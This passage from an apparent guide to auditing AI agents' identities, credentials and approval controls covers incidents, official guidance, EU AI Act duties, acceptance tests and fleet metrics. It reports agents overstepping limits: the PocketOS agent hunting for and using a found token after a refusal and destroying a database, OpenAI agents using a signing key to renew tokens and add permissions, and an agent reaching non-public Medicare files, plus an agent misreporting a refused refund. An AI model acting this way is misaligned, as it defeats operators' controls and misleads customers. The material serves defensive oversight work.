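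Short-lived tokens would have protected Cloudflare's own records much less. Cloudflare's timeline shows that the thief's final export took three minutes and 22 seconds, from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, so a ten-minute token like the shop's would have lasted long enough. The thief had also been inside the systems where Drift kept its tokens, and might have been able to get new ones there. Suspicious activity in Salesloft's and Drift's systems continued until 5 September, according to the investigation that Clari/Salesloft summarises.

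A step-up check on large exports might have stopped that theft, because somebody at Cloudflare would have received a request to approve an export that nobody there had started. But Salesforce would have had to enforce the check, since the thief could have avoided one in Drift's software by sending the stolen token straight to Salesforce.

Token expiry would have protected PocketOS only if the token had expired before the agent found it. An agent with a token created that morning could have done the same damage, and it took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and revoke the token. A step-up check at Railway would have been a better defence, as long as a person had to approve it.

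In OpenAI's case, neither token expiry nor a step-up check in the package store would have been enough once the agents had the store's signing key. They could use the key to replace expired tokens and to add any permission the check required.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent got in through the portal's public reporting interface without a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Credential lifetimes played no part in the incident, because there was no token to expire and no extra permission to request. The portal needed a software fix, and OpenAI needed better limits on where its agents could send requests.

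That case also shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review it started after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

### Six types of failure and their signs

A company can look for most of these problems before an incident, because they show up in ordinary lists of accounts, tokens and connected programs. Inferred permission is harder to look for because it depends on what an agent does when something blocks it, and the best place to check is the log of refused requests. One incident can involve several types of problem. PocketOS appears twice in the table because fixing either of its problems could have saved the database.

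| Failure type | Example | Visible sign | Control that would have limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulated access | Inactive developers in BlueFlag's data who are still administrators | Permissions that nobody has used since the person's work changed | Regular reviews of granted and used permissions |
| Missing owner | The AI office tool connected to a Vercel account | A connected program with no sponsor and no contract | Administrator approval for new connections, which end unless a sponsor renews them |
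| Shared credential | OpenAI's package store | Several agents using one credential at the same time | A separate credential for each agent, limited to downloads |
| Forgotten token | SpyCloud's connection to Drift | A working token for a product the company no longer uses | Revocation when the contract ends, followed by a test that the token fails |
| Excessive scope | PocketOS's token for web addresses | A token that permits more than its recorded purpose | Tokens limited to one kind of operation and one environment |
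| Inferred permission | The PocketOS agent's use of a token it found | An agent searching files for credentials after a refusal | Keeping other credentials out of the agent's reach, and stopping its task when a credential fails |

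## Checking that the controls work

Some of the companies in those incidents had a rule that should have prevented the damage, such as PocketOS's instruction against destructive actions. An auditor judging the shop's refunds agent therefore needs to see the controls block a forbidden action, as well as read that they exist. In a March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the fine-grained control people expect from identity systems and what companies have put in place.

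### Advice and law

Most official guidance on agents is advisory. The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, carries a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), written with the National Security Agency and CISA, describes its ten practices as voluntary.

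On 27 October, NIST also published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a blog series on agents. A blog post creates no duties, so an auditor shouldn't report a departure from the tenets as a breach.

Advice can still bind the shop if a customer's contract or the shop's own security policy requires it. The auditor should record the source of the requirement beside each finding.

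The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on logging and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to assign oversight to competent people and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

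High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging a person's creditworthiness. Refunds for broken lamps aren't on the list, so these duties probably don't cover the refunds agent, whatever the date. The duties could apply if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether the duties bind a high-risk agent today depends on whether that postponement has become law, so the auditor should take the date from the Act's current consolidated text rather than a summary. Systems that were on the market before the starting date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

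### What the guidance asks for

| Topic | Six-agency guidance | US incident practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileges | The minimum for the task, with just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | The minimum for the task, with network access limited to listed destinations where possible |
| Identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, recorded in a registry | Credential management, as part of general preparation |
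| Approval | A person approves high-impact actions, and designers or operators decide which those are | A written policy for defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement |
| Retirement | No section on it | Shutting down unwanted activity, and checking containment before agents resume |

The six agencies' guidance on identity is specific enough to test. They want the operator to compare the registry with the agents actually running, and to refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. They also say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and that every delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

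Neither document describes how to retire an agent that has finished its job. The six agencies come closest when they recommend that credentials expire when the job ends and that elevated rights be removed immediately. An agent could meet both recommendations and still have a working helpdesk account a year later, so the auditor has to take the retirement steps from the shop's own procedure.

The six-agency guidance also sets no maximum lifetime for a credential. In September, NIST finalised separate guidance on protecting tokens, which Mascellino reports limits access tokens to an hour.

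A larger gap is that the six agencies ask for cryptographic signing of authorised commands but don't say that an approval must cover the exact arguments. A shop could sign a "session approved" message, claim to have followed the advice, and still let the agent change the card on a refund.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents that read the same request can all make the same mistake, so the auditor should check what information each agent sees and where it comes from.

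The six-agency guidance doesn't cover approval fatigue, which NIST warned about in August. An auditor who used only that guidance might therefore praise an organization for requiring human approval of every agent action.

The guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the controls it describes for high-impact ones. Read strictly, this restriction would rule out the 400-dollar sofa refund even with the manager's approval. A more workable reading is that the shop must justify each permission beyond routine work, and that the agent should never gain such a permission on its own.

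### Incidents with and without an attacker

The US practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. "SI", short for super intelligence, appears in them in place of the "AI" in NIST's earlier pages.

NIST defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The coat refund would qualify if the agent found an administrator's key and used it. If the shop had already cancelled the key and the payment service refused the call, that would probably be a near-miss, which organisations following the practices should also define and score.

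The 45-dollar refund that a customer obtained with a misleading message would not count as a control incident. Under the definition, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The shop could therefore lose money to such messages every week and still truthfully report no control incidents. Its incident log should cover both control incidents and actions caused by prompt injection, and record who or what started each one.

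### NIST's unfinished project

NIST has not yet built and tested an example deployment that an auditor could compare with the shop. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, is still considering whether to build one for agents.

Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the NCCoE's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The comment period closed on 2 April, but the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It hasn't decided whether a demonstration or some other product would be most useful.

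If the project goes ahead, Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with implementation details from NCCoE's laboratories. The first stage would cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's own AI assistant writing to the shop for a refund.

The concept paper consists largely of questions. These five matter most to someone auditing the refunds agent:

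- How can a company establish least privilege when it can't fully predict an agent's actions?
- Should the details in an agent's identity record be fixed, or change with each task?
- How should a system tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, who decides how sensitive the result is and whether the user may see it?
- How can agents log their actions and intentions so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed?

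The shop has answers to some of these, such as limits on amounts and recipients for the first. But those answers are the shop's own design choices, and because the auditor has no official answers to compare them with, testing is the best substitute.

### Five acceptance tests

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a refund, then retry it with a different card | The gateway refuses and nobody gets paid | The digests of both versions, the refusal, and the payment service's own list of payments |
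| Approve a refund, then pause the agent until the approval expires | The gateway refuses, and the case goes back to a person | The expiry time, the time of the decision, and the state of the case |
| Record that a sponsor has left | A new sponsor accepts the agent, or its access ends on schedule | The leaving date from staff records, the notices, and the acceptance or suspension |
| Retire an agent and retry its credentials | Every service refuses every credential | The time and response of each attempt |
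| Use a working certificate for an agent that isn't in the registry | The authorization server refuses | The registry's history and the refusal |

These tests should use a script in place of the agent. If the tester asks the real refunds agent to change the card on an approved refund, the model may refuse, and the test then shows only that the model refused that time. A script sends the forbidden call every time, so the test shows whether the gateway blocks it. NIST recommends testing controls with AI systems as well as people before deployment, but only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm a critical system.

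As in the shop's retirement checks, each test also needs a matching request that should succeed, since a broken gateway would pass all five.

To check that the gateway rejects arguments changed after approval, the tester approves two identical 60-dollar refunds on dummy orders. She sends the first unchanged, which should work, and then sends it again, which should fail. She sends the second with a different card, which should also fail. She repeats the test with a new approval for each change, altering only the amount and then only the order number, because a gateway might check the amount but not the card.

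One successful refusal may not be enough. Suppose the shop runs four copies of its gateway, one of them still has old software that doesn't check the card, and each call goes to a random copy. The chance of missing the fault is:

```text
one attempt:    0.75       = 75%
ten attempts:   0.75^10    = 5.6%
```

It is better to test each copy directly. The shop should also repeat the test whenever it updates the gateway or the agent's software, since an update can bring back an old fault.

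To test expiry during a task, the script waits until the approval has ended at 14:10 and sends the refund at 14:11. A harder version of the test sends it at 14:09:59 and delays it inside the gateway until after 14:10. The shop has to decide beforehand which moment counts, and the safest choice is the moment of payment. The gateway and the payment service also need synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by 40 seconds, nobody can tell from the logs whether a payment made within a few seconds of 14:10 was late.

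The tester should then look at the case itself, because the agent may have told the customer that the money is on its way even though the gateway correctly refused.

**A missing sponsor.** The shop's deadlines for finding a new sponsor take four weeks to run out, so the tester can shorten them in the test copy. That test can show that the process works, but not that the live system has the right deadlines. To check the live system, the auditor can start from the list of employees who left in the past year and trace what happened to each agent they sponsored. Starting from the list of agents would miss any that disappeared from it when their sponsor left.

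**Retirement.** The tester runs the whole retirement procedure on a test agent that has a sub-agent, a nightly job and an account in each outside service. Retiring an agent that has only a certificate would be too easy a test.

To check whether a system rejects unregistered agents, the tester creates an agent, gives it a certificate, and removes its registry entry without revoking the certificate. Many systems will still accept the agent because they check only whether a certificate is genuine and unexpired.

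The evidence has to come from systems that the agent can't alter. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The auditor should also compare two independent records, such as the gateway's log and the payment service's list of payments, because a faulty gateway could log a refusal and send the payment anyway.

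Matching logs is harder when a task crosses several companies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes an exploratory session at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting on tracing agents' delegation and interactions. She also asks why people want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. A log that names Ruth and her customer lets an accountant trace a refund, but it also records what Ruth did all day.

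The six agencies want logs of prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as tool calls, but acknowledge that these logs become very large and repetitive. The shop could keep the refunds agent's short record of approvals and payments for years and delete its full conversations much sooner.

### Measures for a fleet of 200 agents

Tests show whether a control works on a particular day, and measures can show whether a company keeps it working across many agents. These five are simple to calculate:

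```text
live sponsor share    = agents whose sponsor still works here and has confirmed
                        the agent in the past six months / agents in the registry

permissions used      = granted permissions used in the past year
                        / all granted permissions

median credential age = the middle value of (now - time of issue),
                        over all working credentials

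revocation delay      = time of last accepted call - time of revocation
                        (zero if the services accepted no later call)

approval load         = approval requests / (approvers × working days)
```

Suppose a company has 200 registered agents, with these illustrative figures:

| Measure | Figures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live sponsor share | 184 of 200 agents | 92% |
| Permissions used | 1,800 of 2,400 | 75% |
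| Median credential age | 460 credentials | 3.6 hours |
| Revocation delay | 20 revocations in three months | Median of zero |
| Approval load | 900 requests in one day, 45 approvers | 20 each |

A manager could present all five as good news, and each could hide a serious problem.

The sponsor figure counts only registered agents. If a search of network and payment logs finds another 30, the share falls from 92 percent to 184 out of 230, or 80 percent. The figure also counts every agent with a live sponsor equally, even if one manager sponsors 70 of them and confirms them all with a single click. The company should report how many unregistered agents it found and the most agents that any one person sponsors.

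A score based on the share of permissions used favors broad permissions. An agent whose only permission is "administrator" scores 100 percent after using it once. The company could also raise its score from 75 to 86 percent by deleting 300 harmless unused permissions while leaving another 300 that allow agents to change bank details. It should keep a separate count of permissions that can move money, delete data or change access.

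The median credential age is low because short-lived credentials outnumber the rest. Say each of 200 agents has an access token less than ten minutes old and a certificate that it replaces every 24 hours, and 60 of the agents also have a static key. When the 460 credentials are sorted from youngest to oldest, the 200 tokens come first, so the median falls between the 30th and 31st youngest certificates. If the certificates' ages are evenly spread over the day, that is about 3.6 hours. The median would be the same whether the 60 keys were three days old or three years old. Reporting the median and the oldest age for each type of credential would show how old the keys are, but it would still leave out any credential the company doesn't know about, such as a token in a forgotten file.

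Suppose that 15 of the 20 agents made no accepted call after revocation, four made their last one six minutes later, and one kept using the helpdesk for 26 hours. The median revocation delay is zero, but most of the 15 agents may simply have had nothing to do, and their tokens might have worked all week. To get a meaningful figure, the company can use each revoked credential to send each service a harmless lookup every 30 seconds until the service refuses, then report the longest delay. The delay also excludes any time before revocation, so it can be zero even for an agent that misused its access for three weeks before anyone noticed.

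The approval load is an average, so it can look manageable even when one approver is overloaded. If 45 approvers average 20 requests a day and 44 of them get ten each, the last one gets 460, or about one a minute for eight hours. The company should also report the busiest approver's load.

A falling approval load isn't necessarily an improvement either, because it drops whenever somebody chooses "always allow" or removes a trigger. The company can check for this by counting how many large payments went through under reusable approvals. It can also plant a few requests that a careful person would refuse, and set the gateway never to carry them out. An approver who accepts every planted request provides little oversight, even with only three requests a day to review.
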